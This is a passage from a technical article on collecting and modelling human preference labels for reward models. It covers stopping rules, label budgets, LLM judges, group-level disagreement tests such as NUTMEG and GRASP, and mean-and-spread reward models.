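| 70% | 73% | 1% | 26% | 12.0 |
| 60% | 41% | 5% | 54% | 15.1 |
| 50% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 67% | 16.3 |

The rule saves many labels on lopsided pairs and few on close ones. It also produces a false majority for a third of the evenly divided pairs, because it checks after every label, and each check is another chance for a random streak to look like a majority. Without the limit, this would eventually happen for every evenly divided pair.

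If the true shares in a dataset are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, at least 95 percent of the announced majorities will still be right. The mistakes are concentrated among the close pairs, which matter most to a developer interested in disagreement.

*How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), which studies stopping rules for adaptive sensing, points out that a rule's threshold is not its overall rate of false announcements. It recommends choosing the threshold and the maximum number of samples together to keep false announcements below a chosen limit. In our example, raising the threshold from 95 to 99 percent reduces false majorities on evenly divided pairs from 33 to 7 percent, but the rule then needs six unanimous labels instead of four to stop early.

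Statisticians have also developed rules whose error guarantee holds however often the results are checked. *CITE* (2026) describes one for finding the answer a language model gives most often. In a simplified version for two answers, A starts with a score of 1. Each vote for A multiplies the score by 1 + λ, and each vote for B multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. In an evenly divided population, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, even with unlimited labels. B has its own score, calculated the same way.

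With λ = 0.5, the rule stops after eight unanimous votes. A smaller λ works better for a population split 60–40, but even with λ = 0.2 the rule needs about 150 labels on average. *CITE* combines several values of λ because nobody knows in advance how evenly annotators will split on a question.

### A way out for close pairs

A rule that stops only when it has reliably found a majority will usually run forever on an evenly divided pair, so it needs a second way to stop. One option is to stop when the population is probably close to evenly divided. However, even if the votes stay exactly level, it takes over 90 labels to be 95 percent sure that the true share of people who prefer either response is between 40 and 60 percent. About 20 labels are enough for a range of 30 to 70 percent.

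A developer with a smaller budget has to limit the number of labels per pair. A pair that reaches the limit should go into the dataset as "unresolved", together with its vote count. Recording it as a tie would be wrong, because even when the population of annotators splits 60–40, the rule in the table leaves the pair undecided more than half the time.

*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced jointly by people and AI, can accept a label, send it to arbitration or leave it unresolved, with a penalty to keep it from choosing the last option too readily. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) allows at most three labels per image. It stops all labeling when the number of finished images hasn't grown for five rounds, and suggests sending the rest to experts. Expert review makes sense for photographs, but it can't settle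 which tone a panicking user should prefer.

### What published stopping rules save

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, studied 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions on an annotation platform run by Microsoft. The gap between the two most common answers varied widely, so any fixed number of labels would be wasteful for some questions and too small for others. Their rule stops after t labels if the leading answer is ahead by at least

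C√t − εt

where the developer chooses C and ε. With C = 2 and ε = 0.25, for example, the required lead is three votes after four labels and four votes after 16. It then shrinks, reaching zero after 64 labels, so the rule always stops by then. The εt term thus provides a way out for close items, at the price of more errors on them. But the rule still returns the leading answer, so a nearly even item receives an ordinary label, and its closeness is lost unless the developer saves the votes.

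*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that weighs the cost of another label against the expected reduction in error, and chooses the next annotator based on estimated error rates. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule for deciding whether to collect another label, developed for Meta, where most practical tasks collect at most three labels per item. The rule estimates each annotator's accuracy from how similar their labels are to others'.

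*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for repeated answers from a language model. The rule can also return no answer if a majority looks unreachable within the budget.

| Rule | Task | Labels or samples used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Inference between sentences | About 6 per item instead of 10 | About the same error, 11% |
| Li and colleagues | Inference between sentences | 43% of all labels | 92.1% accuracy, against 92.9% with all labels |
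| Li and colleagues | Photographs of two bird species | 30% of all labels | 85.7% accuracy, against 89.1% with all labels |
| Meir and colleagues | An image dataset at Meta | 81% of the baseline's labels | Same accuracy as the baseline |
| Liu and colleagues | School mathematics, answered by a model | 78% of the samples | No answer to 18.8% of questions |

The bird result is less impressive than it looks. The paper describes it as 96 percent of the best possible accuracy, but the error rate rose by almost a third, from 10.9 to 14.3 percent. Meta's baseline chose the number of labels at random, so it was easy to beat.

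None of these tests used preference pairs. Most of the tasks have a right answer, and the savings come from items on which annotators quickly agree. In MultiPref, annotators diverged on 39 percent of pairs, so a stopping rule would probably save less there. Liu and colleagues also proved that the number of samples needed to establish which of two answers has the majority grows at least with the inverse square of the gap between their vote shares. The gap is 80 points for a 90–10 split and 20 points for a 60–40 split, so the closer split needs about 16 times as many labels.

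Methods that rate annotators by their agreement with others also have the same problem as weighted voting, because they rate people with unusual tastes as unreliable.

Stopping rules also make soft labels too extreme, because they tend to end collection when one response happens to be far ahead. Under the 95 percent rule with a limit of 20 labels, pairs on which 70 percent of people prefer A end with an average recorded share of 77 percent for A. A developer who wants to know how divided people are should collect a number of labels that doesn't depend on the answers.

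### How many labels a model needs

Training a model may take fewer labels per item than measuring each item's label distribution precisely, because the model can learn from similar items. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 natural language inference items with 100 labels each. Kohli trained models on soft labels calculated from 3 to 100 randomly chosen annotators per item, then evaluated them on new items.

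The study measured how closely the model predicted the share of people who gave each answer. It also measured whether the model was most uncertain about the items that divided people most, which matters for choosing items to review. The table shows how much of the total improvement each number of labels achieved, where 0 percent is a model trained on majority labels and 100 percent is a model trained on labels from the full set of annotators. The last two columns come from a smaller test with ratings of whether a conversation is safe.

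| Labels per item | Inference: matching shares | Inference: ranking by ambiguity | Safety: matching shares | Safety: ranking by ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Estimates of each answer's share improve little beyond about 10 labels per item, while ranking items by ambiguity takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that the accuracy of the estimated shares depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few annotators can show fairly well. Ranking also depends on the shares of the less common answers, which small samples often miss.

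These results are consistent with the figure of 96 labels. With three labels per item, each soft label is very inaccurate, but the errors partly cancel out when the model is trained on more than 2,000 items. The trained model can even be a better measure of disagreement than three labels on the item itself. The amount of disagreement among three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with the amount among all 100, while a model trained on three labels per item reached 0.57 on items it had never seen. Ten labels on the item itself reached 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on all 100 annotators.

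These results suggest that soft labels from three to five annotators may already be worth training reward models on, though the exact thresholds may not transfer. Kohli used all 100 labels on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, which a developer with a small budget couldn't do. Language inference also has three possible answers, and people may disagree about it for different reasons than they do about preferences. The safety ratings have two answers, like a preference pair, but Kohli calls that test exploratory because it differed from the main one in several ways. Repeating the experiment on preferences would require a dataset with dozens of labels per pair, and MultiPref has four.

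### More pairs or more labels per pair

Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether a developer with money for 10,000 labels should buy one label on each of 10,000 pairs or five on each of 2,000. The answer depends partly on whether the labels are for training a model or testing it.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that test data needs more ratings per item. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, including ratings of offensive tweets and toxic comments, and then simulated comparisons between a better and a worse AI model. With many common measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item weren't enough to distinguish the two reliably. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item and testing on fewer items sometimes worked best.

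That simulation treated every rating as independent, but in practice the same person rates many items. If one of five raters is unusually strict, all the items that person rates look more toxic, and having the same five people rate more items doesn't remove the error. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated this kind of simulation while preserving each rater's habits across items, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They compared an AI model that matched the human ratings with a copy that had 30 percent of its answers randomly changed.

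When the researchers measured how well each model matched the distribution of ratings, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 for conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. The toxicity test also needed 1,000 ratings in total instead of 500. These figures are rough because the researchers tried only a few values above 10.

The safety result means collecting 100 ratings on each of just 10 conversations. That may be enough to detect an artificial difference spread at random over all the answers. But a real model might fail only on certain topics, which 10 conversations could easily miss.

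The best choice also depends on the measure. When Pandita and colleagues scored the models against the majority label for each toxic comment, one rating per comment worked best, although accounting for rater habits raised the total number of ratings from 500 to 2,500. A developer who wants to test whether a reward model predicts how people split between two responses needs many labels per pair, while one who only cares about the majority label may do better with more pairs.

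For training, the case for labeling more pairs is stronger. Homan and colleagues cite earlier work that favored single labels on more items. In Cheng and colleagues' model, too, a fifth label on an old pair is worth no more than a first label on a new one. Developers mostly follow this approach. To imitate typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair.

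But more pairs don't help if their labels are poor. In an early experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. About 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough to train a reward model that beat the best previous open one. A dataset with a single label per pair also gives no direct evidence of disagreement. A sensible compromise is to collect one label on most pairs and several on a random sample, with some annotators labeling the same pair more than once.

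### Which pairs to send back

If the budget allows extra labels on only some pairs, the obvious choices are the pairs people disagree on. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that a model could predict moderately well how much people would disagree from the items alone, and suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people. However, its models tended to underestimate disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, so they would miss some of the most important cases.

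Annotators can disagree about an item we already know a lot about. If ten annotators have split 5–5 on one pair and a single annotator has judged another, the first pair shows more disagreement, but one more label will change our estimate of annotators' preferences much more for the second pair.

Lail (2026) turned this distinction into a method in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. A language model first predicts how people will divide on an item. A statistical model then combines the prediction with any human labels and splits the remaining uncertainty into disagreement among people and ignorance about how they divide. Only the ignorance can be reduced with more labels, so the method sends back the items where it is greatest.

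Lail tested it on ChaosNLI, where each item already had 0 to 10 labels. Each method chose a tenth of the items to receive more labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error from the estimated shares, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, and the test couldn't distinguish this from choosing by ignorance. The language model's predictions were about equally trustworthy for all items, so ignorance depended almost entirely on how many labels an item already had.

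This result is of limited use for a dataset like MultiPref, where every pair has four labels, so the number of labels can't be used to rank them. Lail notes that ranking by ignorance and ranking by total uncertainty give nearly the same order when all items have the same amount of evidence. It is then reasonable to start with the 2–2 splits, at least if the aim is to find the majority.

Sending back only disputed pairs can miss disagreement, though. If 70 percent of people prefer A, three annotators will all agree 37 percent of the time, and a developer who adds labels only after a disagreement will miss the disagreement in those pairs. HelpSteer2 added annotators in this way, after large differences in scores. Sending back a random sample of the unanimous pairs as well would show how much disagreement the first labels missed.

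Other methods choose between relabeling old items and labeling new ones. *ActiveLab* (2023) repeatedly scores both labeled and unlabeled items and requests whichever label seems more useful, but it aims for one consensus label per item. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes research on label variation for overlooking that this variation can contain both errors and legitimate differences. A method that assumes every disagreement is an error may keep buying more labels for a pair on which annotators will never agree.

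### Language models as extra annotators

Language models can add labels to a small panel cheaply, but only the first few help because the models' answers are too similar. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label three sets of ChaosNLI items and measured how far the models' combined label shares were from the human shares. The error was as large as that of only 2.3, 3.4 or 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the set.

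Adding more models would hardly help. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4 people. People's sampling errors cancel out as a panel grows, but the models share many of their mistakes, so adding models doesn't remove those mistakes. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) presents a method for choosing the cheapest sufficient group of models for each item. The paper assumes that the models' outputs are independent and acknowledges that this may not be true.

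AI judgments can be good value even if they contribute little. At Lambert's prices, 32 of them cost less than 32 cents, while two to four human labels would cost two to four dollars. Asking one model to predict how people will divide may be even cheaper. In Lail's test, such a prediction was worth about five human labels. The two studies measured this differently, so we can't conclude that one prediction is better than 32 judgments, but both suggest that models can replace a handful of people at most. Both also used language inference, so a model's prediction could be worth more or less for preferences.

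Developers can't rely on a model to recognize when it needs human help. In Lail's test, the model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but the gap between its predictions and the human shares was about three times the gap between one half of the annotators and the other. Models also have difficulty checking factual answers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, found that a model asked once to judge an answer approved between 38 and 94 percent of wrong answers.

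Models also cannot replace repeated answers from the same annotator, which are needed to separate response noise from persistent disagreement. Asking a model twice to compare the warm and blunt responses measures the model's consistency, so finding out whether the annotator who chose the blunt response would choose it again next week requires asking that annotator again.

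## Testing whether a split follows groups of annotators

Few datasets contain repeated answers, but some record who the annotators were. If younger annotators mostly choose the warm response and older ones mostly choose the blunt one, response noise can't explain the whole split, because random slips don't depend on age. This kind of pattern is the evidence researchers cite most often for keeping a disagreement.

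A gap between groups sets a minimum for τ, the persistent disagreement. Suppose half the population is under thirty, and 80 percent of the younger half but only 40 percent of the older half choose the warm response. The average leans are then 0.6 and −0.2, and the variance between them is 0.16. Stable differences among people of the same age can only add to this, so τ is at least 0.16. The overall split is 60–40, so τ could be as high as 0.96. The rest of the disagreement could come from noise or from firm views unrelated to age.

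This calculation needs only one answer per person, but it assumes we know each group's true share. With small groups, much of the observed gap may be due to chance.

### Gaps that arise by chance

MultiPref is one of the few preference datasets that allow a comparison between groups of annotators on the same items, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. In PRISM, no two people judged the same item, and the public version of HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels to 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

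Two identical groups could produce that result, so it doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers differ. If every annotator independently chose the better response 80 percent of the time, the two groups would pick opposite winners on 11 percent of such pairs.

A better test would also count the pairs on which the four annotators split 2–2 with one expert on each side. If expertise makes no difference, these splits should be twice as common as splits of experts against crowdworkers. Experts split against crowdworkers on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 pairs, or about 265, so we would expect about 530 splits with an expert on each side. A much lower number would be good evidence that the groups differ, but Jha doesn't report this comparison.

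### Shuffling the raters

A permutation test is a general way to make this comparison. It keeps everyone's answers fixed, randomly shuffles the group memberships many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

Researchers have applied it to DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 104 reliable raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

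Shuffling the race labels among these 48 people would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time. But if votes on all 350 conversations were this close, about nine conversations would show such a gap by chance. The history of lynching makes race a plausible explanation for this gap, but the 2 percent would mean little if someone had picked the conversation only because its gap was large.

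In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure agreement across all 350 conversations instead of picking out single ones. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group, then a similar coefficient between members and everyone else, and divide the first by the second. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Each shuffle keeps all of a rater's answers together, so an unusually strict rater stays unusually strict.

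| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All three ratios were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But even White men, who had the highest ratio of any group, agreed with one another only a little more than with other people. Asian women agreed less with one another than with everyone else, so a single label for the group would represent few of them well.

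Testing many groups, like searching many conversations, can produce positive results by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups on seven measures each, and 32 of the 140 results passed the threshold. Under the paper's definition of p-values, a result passes if it falls in the lowest or highest 5 percent of shuffles, so about 14 would pass by chance alone. Six results remained after a correction for multiple tests, and four of those concern White men, a group of nine annotators.

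The researchers recommend using such tests for exploration, for example to decide which kinds of raters to recruit. A developer who wants to keep separate labels for a group should confirm the difference with new raters, or at least choose the groups before looking at the answers.

### A strict group or a strict person

Suppose a dataset has only a few annotators over sixty, and one of them rates 50 comments, almost all as offensive. An analysis that treats every rating as independent will count that person's ratings as 50 pieces of evidence that older people are easily offended, rather than one.

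Multilevel models address this problem by giving each annotator and each item its own term:

rating = overall level + annotator's strictness + item's severity + effects of age, gender and so on + noise

The model attributes a difference in ratings to age only if the difference appears across enough people of different ages. *Who and What?* applied such a model to offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 comments and 262 annotators, and found no clear effect of any annotator characteristic on its own. An earlier analysis of the same ratings had found demographic effects, but it had no term for each annotator's strictness. The effects may be small rather than absent, because the newer method is designed to shrink uncertain effects towards zero.

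Groups can also differ on some items but not on average. In the same analysis, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. For example, a developer who only compares how often each age group prefers warm responses might miss a difference that appears when the user is grieving.

In the DICES study, Homan and colleagues fit multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. Some combinations of race and gender had a clear effect, though neither did alone. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

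It is hard to tell how much of the variation these characteristics explain. Adding them to a model that already had a term for each rater raised the share explained only from 58.8 to 60.4 percent. That increase is a poor measure, because the rater terms already account for anything constant about each person. Without those terms, the characteristics explained 28 percent, but this figure includes the phase of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences.

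### One true label per group

A developer who accepts that groups differ still has to separate each group's view from its members' mistakes. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, do this with a model based on MACE, which assumes that annotators either give the one true answer or ignore the item. NUTMEG instead assumes one true answer per group:

1. For each item, each group has a true label. Before seeing any answers, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
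2. Each annotator has a fixed probability of "spamming", which covers carelessness and honest mistakes as well as cheating.
3. An annotator who isn't spamming gives the true label of their group.
4. An annotator who is spamming picks a label according to a personal habit, such as always clicking the first option.

NUTMEG takes only the annotators' answers and group memberships as input. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating each group's labels and estimating each annotator's probability of spamming, until both settle. The starting assumption is that most annotators are either very reliable or very unreliable.

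In the running example, annotators 1 to 3, who are under thirty, chose the warm response, and annotators 4 and 5, who are older, chose the blunt one. Suppose each annotator spams 20 percent of the time by clicking at random. Half of those clicks match the true label for the annotator's group, so each annotator gives that label 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The odds are then 9³ = 729 to 1 that the younger group's true label is the warm response, and 9² = 81 to 1 that the older group's is the blunt one. Under a model with a single true label, the odds in favor of the warm response would be 9 to 1, and annotators 4 and 5 would probably be wrong.

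Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, 80 percent of them in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five answers. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that estimate a single true label became less accurate for the minority, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which treats genuine disagreement as spam.

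NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Apart from a step that fills in missing labels, it amounts to running MACE separately in each group, because nothing in the model links one group's label to another's. With five answers per item and a 20 percent minority, only about a quarter of the items have two or more minority answers. Many of the others have only one, so a single careless answer can be mistaken for the whole group's view. This probably helps explain why NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between groups that rarely disagreed.

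The smaller the minority, the more labels each item needs. With 30 percent of annotators in the minority, five labels per item were enough to recover its true label 92 percent of the time. With 10 percent, the same accuracy would take more than 15. Both figures correspond to about one and a half minority answers per item, so recruiting more members of a small group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone. The 92 percent is only 12 points better than copying the majority's true labels, which would have been right for the minority 80 percent of the time because the groups disagreed on only 20 percent of items in this test.

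The researchers then trained models on POPQUORN labels and checked how well the models predicted the answers of new annotators from each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels worked better than majority-vote, MACE or unmerged labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups don't differ systematically on offensiveness, which fits the multilevel analysis of the same ratings.

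### Divisions that demographic groups miss

NUTMEG can only find divisions between the groups it is given. Suppose annotators are grouped by age, and in both age groups 60 percent of people always want warmth and 40 percent always want bluntness. NUTMEG then labels both groups "warm" and counts the people who want bluntness as frequent spammers. The artificial data couldn't expose this weakness because everyone in a group had the same true opinion.

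Real groups are rarely so uniform. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual answers, using about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. The basic model had a separate output for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept the shared layer but assigned people to groups at random.

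The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or over the random groups. For women, for example, the average scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

Demographics may still be useful despite this result, because the training data already included roughly 15 labels from a typical annotator. Knowing someone's age may add little once we know how they answered 15 questions, but it may help when we know nothing else about them. NUTMEG's politeness test was an example of the second case, since the model predicted the answers of people whose labels were not in its training data. A comparison with random groups would make that result more convincing. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025),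 trained language models to predict answers from demographic descriptions on five tasks. The models improved, but mostly by learning how particular annotators behaved.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found an association of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between people's political ideology and whether they labeled election posts as speculation. Most other associations in that study were weaker. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on labels for tweets once its model accounted for differences between annotators and between tweets.

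More detailed information about annotators can explain considerably more of their disagreement. In *iNews* (2025), people rated how strongly news posts affected them. The content of the posts explained 13.1 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding a broad set of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6 percent, and using each person's identity instead of these characteristics raised it to 31.7 percent, so the characteristics captured most of the differences between individuals. The usual categories may be too coarse, as Munir and colleagues argue in their criticism of annotation studies for reducing identity to a few labels. But finer categories create more, smaller groups, which require more annotators and more statistical tests.

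### Measuring polarization

Another approach starts from the shape of the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers spread around 3 suggest mild disagreement, while a cluster at each end suggests two camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure called normalized distance from unimodality:

polarization = largest step up when moving away from the tallest bar / height of the tallest bar

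If ten annotators give the five ratings 4, 1, 0, 2 and 3 times, the first bar is the tallest. The largest step up between neighboring bars as you move away from it is from 0 to 2, so polarization is 2/4 = 0.5. Polarization is zero if the bars only get shorter on both sides of the tallest one.

This measure can't detect polarization in ordinary preference labels, because a histogram with only two bars can't have a dip between them. Even a 50–50 split scores zero. The measure can be used on a five-point preference scale, but the results can be odd. If five annotators choose "A slightly better", five choose "B slightly better" and nobody chooses a tie, the polarization score is 1, the maximum, although nobody feels strongly. On a scale without a tie, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, the same ten answers would score zero.

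To attribute polarization to groups, the researchers compare the polarization within a group with the average polarization within randomly formed groups. If men and women hold opposite views, their combined answers have two peaks, while each gender's answers have one. Dividing people by gender then removes much more polarization than dividing them at random.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude from four datasets that race and gender are consistent causes of polarization. Their results are hard to interpret because they give a positive score two different meanings. By their formula, it means that a group's members are more polarized among themselves than random groups are, but in the text they describe it as meaning that the group disagrees with others. The scores also change sign between the two parts of DICES. For African American raters, the score was −0.043 in one and 0.091 in the other.

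The study also reports that some polarization can't be explained by any group of annotators, recorded or not. For each comment, the researchers searched for any three or more annotators whose answers weren't polarized. They always found such a group in DICES, but sometimes found none in two datasets with about five annotators per comment. This difference is mostly due to the number of annotators. Among any 11 people using a five-point scale, at least three must give the same answer, so a group without polarization always exists. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about small panels rather than evidence of a division that no group could explain.

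The researchers found that using more than about 20 annotators per item makes the measure of polarization only slightly more reliable. Only DICES had enough annotators to test this, and most of its conversations weren't polarized. Twenty annotators would also include only about two members of a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, but the measure requires at least three.

### One dissenter out of three

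Most datasets have far fewer than 20 annotators per item. HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, has three per post, who each labeled it as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6 percent), every label was either "hate speech" or "offensive". The researchers suggest that annotators agree about what a post says but disagree about when offense becomes hatred.

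The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels provide some support for this view. When two annotators gave one of these posts different labels, the words they both highlighted made up an average of 59 percent of all the words either had highlighted. When they gave the same label, the figure was 57 percent. Those who disagreed had clearly read the same words, so it is unlikely that many had skimmed the post. But someone who wavered between the two labels, or clicked the wrong one, would also highlight the same words.

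A 2–1 split can't show whether annotators draw the line in different places or one of them made a mistake. Suppose everyone draws the line in the same place, but each annotator gives the wrong label 20 percent of the time. Three annotators will split 2–1 on 48 percent of posts (3 × 0.2 × 0.8). Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but one person in five draws the line elsewhere. On posts that fall between the two lines, three randomly chosen annotators will split 2–1 at the same rate. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds.

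The performance of trained models doesn't show whether the split follows groups of annotators either. The researchers trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one on annotator-level labels. All three matched the majority label on at least 80 percent of undisputed posts but on only 55 to 58 percent of disputed ones. This drop is to be expected whether or not the split follows groups, because the majority label on a disputed post depends heavily on chance.

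Looking at the same annotators across many posts would be more informative. Slips will usually come from a different person each time and go in both directions, while different thresholds will put some people repeatedly on the stricter side. Suppose an annotator chose "hate speech" on 35 of 50 posts that divided people between the two labels, and others who labeled the same posts chose it half the time. A result this high would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. HateXplain identifies its annotators, and 106 of them labeled at least 50 training posts, so researchers could look for such patterns without knowing anyone's age or race.

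### Finding groups from annotators' answers

Clustering extends this idea by grouping annotators according to how they answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both labeled, then use a standard algorithm to group those who agree most. For a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this divided 11 annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Each cluster then gets its own label for each item.

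The researchers collected 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, and 15 of them had enough annotators to cluster. Models trained on cluster labels usually scored higher than models trained on majority labels, but some of the majority-label models had barely learned anything. On the Mozambican Portuguese posts, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as labeling every post neutral, while the cluster-label models scored between 56 and 66.

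Higher scores also don't show that the clusters represent real perspectives, because the researchers scored all models against majority labels. The developer must choose the number of clusters in advance, usually three, and the algorithm will produce that many even if everyone holds the same view. Some annotators will also seem alike by chance. If 11 people label the same ten items by coin toss, about three of the 55 pairs will agree on at least eight items.

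Clusters can also separate careful annotators from careless ones. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) trained a model to represent each annotator as a list of numbers based on their labels. The researchers added artificial annotators who always voted with the majority and others who always voted against it. The model placed the two kinds far apart, and it also tended to arrange real annotators by how often they agreed with the majority. A cluster far from the majority might therefore contain people who hold a minority view or people who weren't paying attention.

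*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) clusters annotators without demographic information and then checks whether the members of each cluster share demographic traits. Shared traits would make a cluster easier to interpret, but a real group may not share any recorded trait. A more direct test is to form the clusters using half of the items and measure agreement on the other half. Members of a real group should still agree more with each other than with other annotators, while similarities that arose by chance should disappear. Annotators who click at random won't agree with one another on the new items, but those who share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, will also pass this test.

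## Training and testing models on disagreement that has been kept

A developer who keeps the disagreement in a dataset still needs a model that can learn from it. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, and Zhang and colleagues found that such models favor one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. Reward models that also predict how much people disagree can detect some pairs of responses that divide annotators, but not reliably enough to guide decisions about individual pairs.

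### What a single score can't express

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They counted a pair as agreed if no annotator preferred the response the majority rejected. On agreed pairs from MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels assigned an average probability of 0.79 to the response it scored higher, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every label.

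Keeping every label made the models less confident overall, but they did not learn which pairs divide people, since they still predicted about as strong a preference on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Lower confidence is desirable on divided pairs but a mistake on agreed pairs, where the only disagreement comes from annotators who called a tie.

The researchers also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. With merged scores, the average gap between two responses fell from 1.57 points on agreed pairs to 1.22 on divided pairs, but only to 1.34 on pairs with strong opinions on both sides, where the conflict was greatest.

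A soft label describes only one pair, so for a new pair the model must predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. A model that gives each response a single score also can't distinguish an evenly divided population from an indifferent one, because the two responses should get equal scores in both cases.

### A mean and a spread for each response

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose predicts two numbers for each response: an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which describes how much annotators' scores vary. The difference between an annotator's scores for A and B then follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with

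mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ is included because an annotator who likes one response will probably like a similar one too. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs, with negative signs, apply to preferences for B.

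Suppose the warm response (A) has an average score 0.5 higher than the blunt one (B), and ρ is zero. If the standard deviations are 1.6 and 1.2, the difference has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2. If they are 0.4 and 0.3, it has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then predicts very different answers, although the average scores are the same:

| Predicted answer | Wide spread (2) | Narrow spread (0.5) |
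|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 2% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 48% |
| Tie | 19% | 48% |
| B slightly better | 15% | 2% |
| B significantly better | 16% | 0% |

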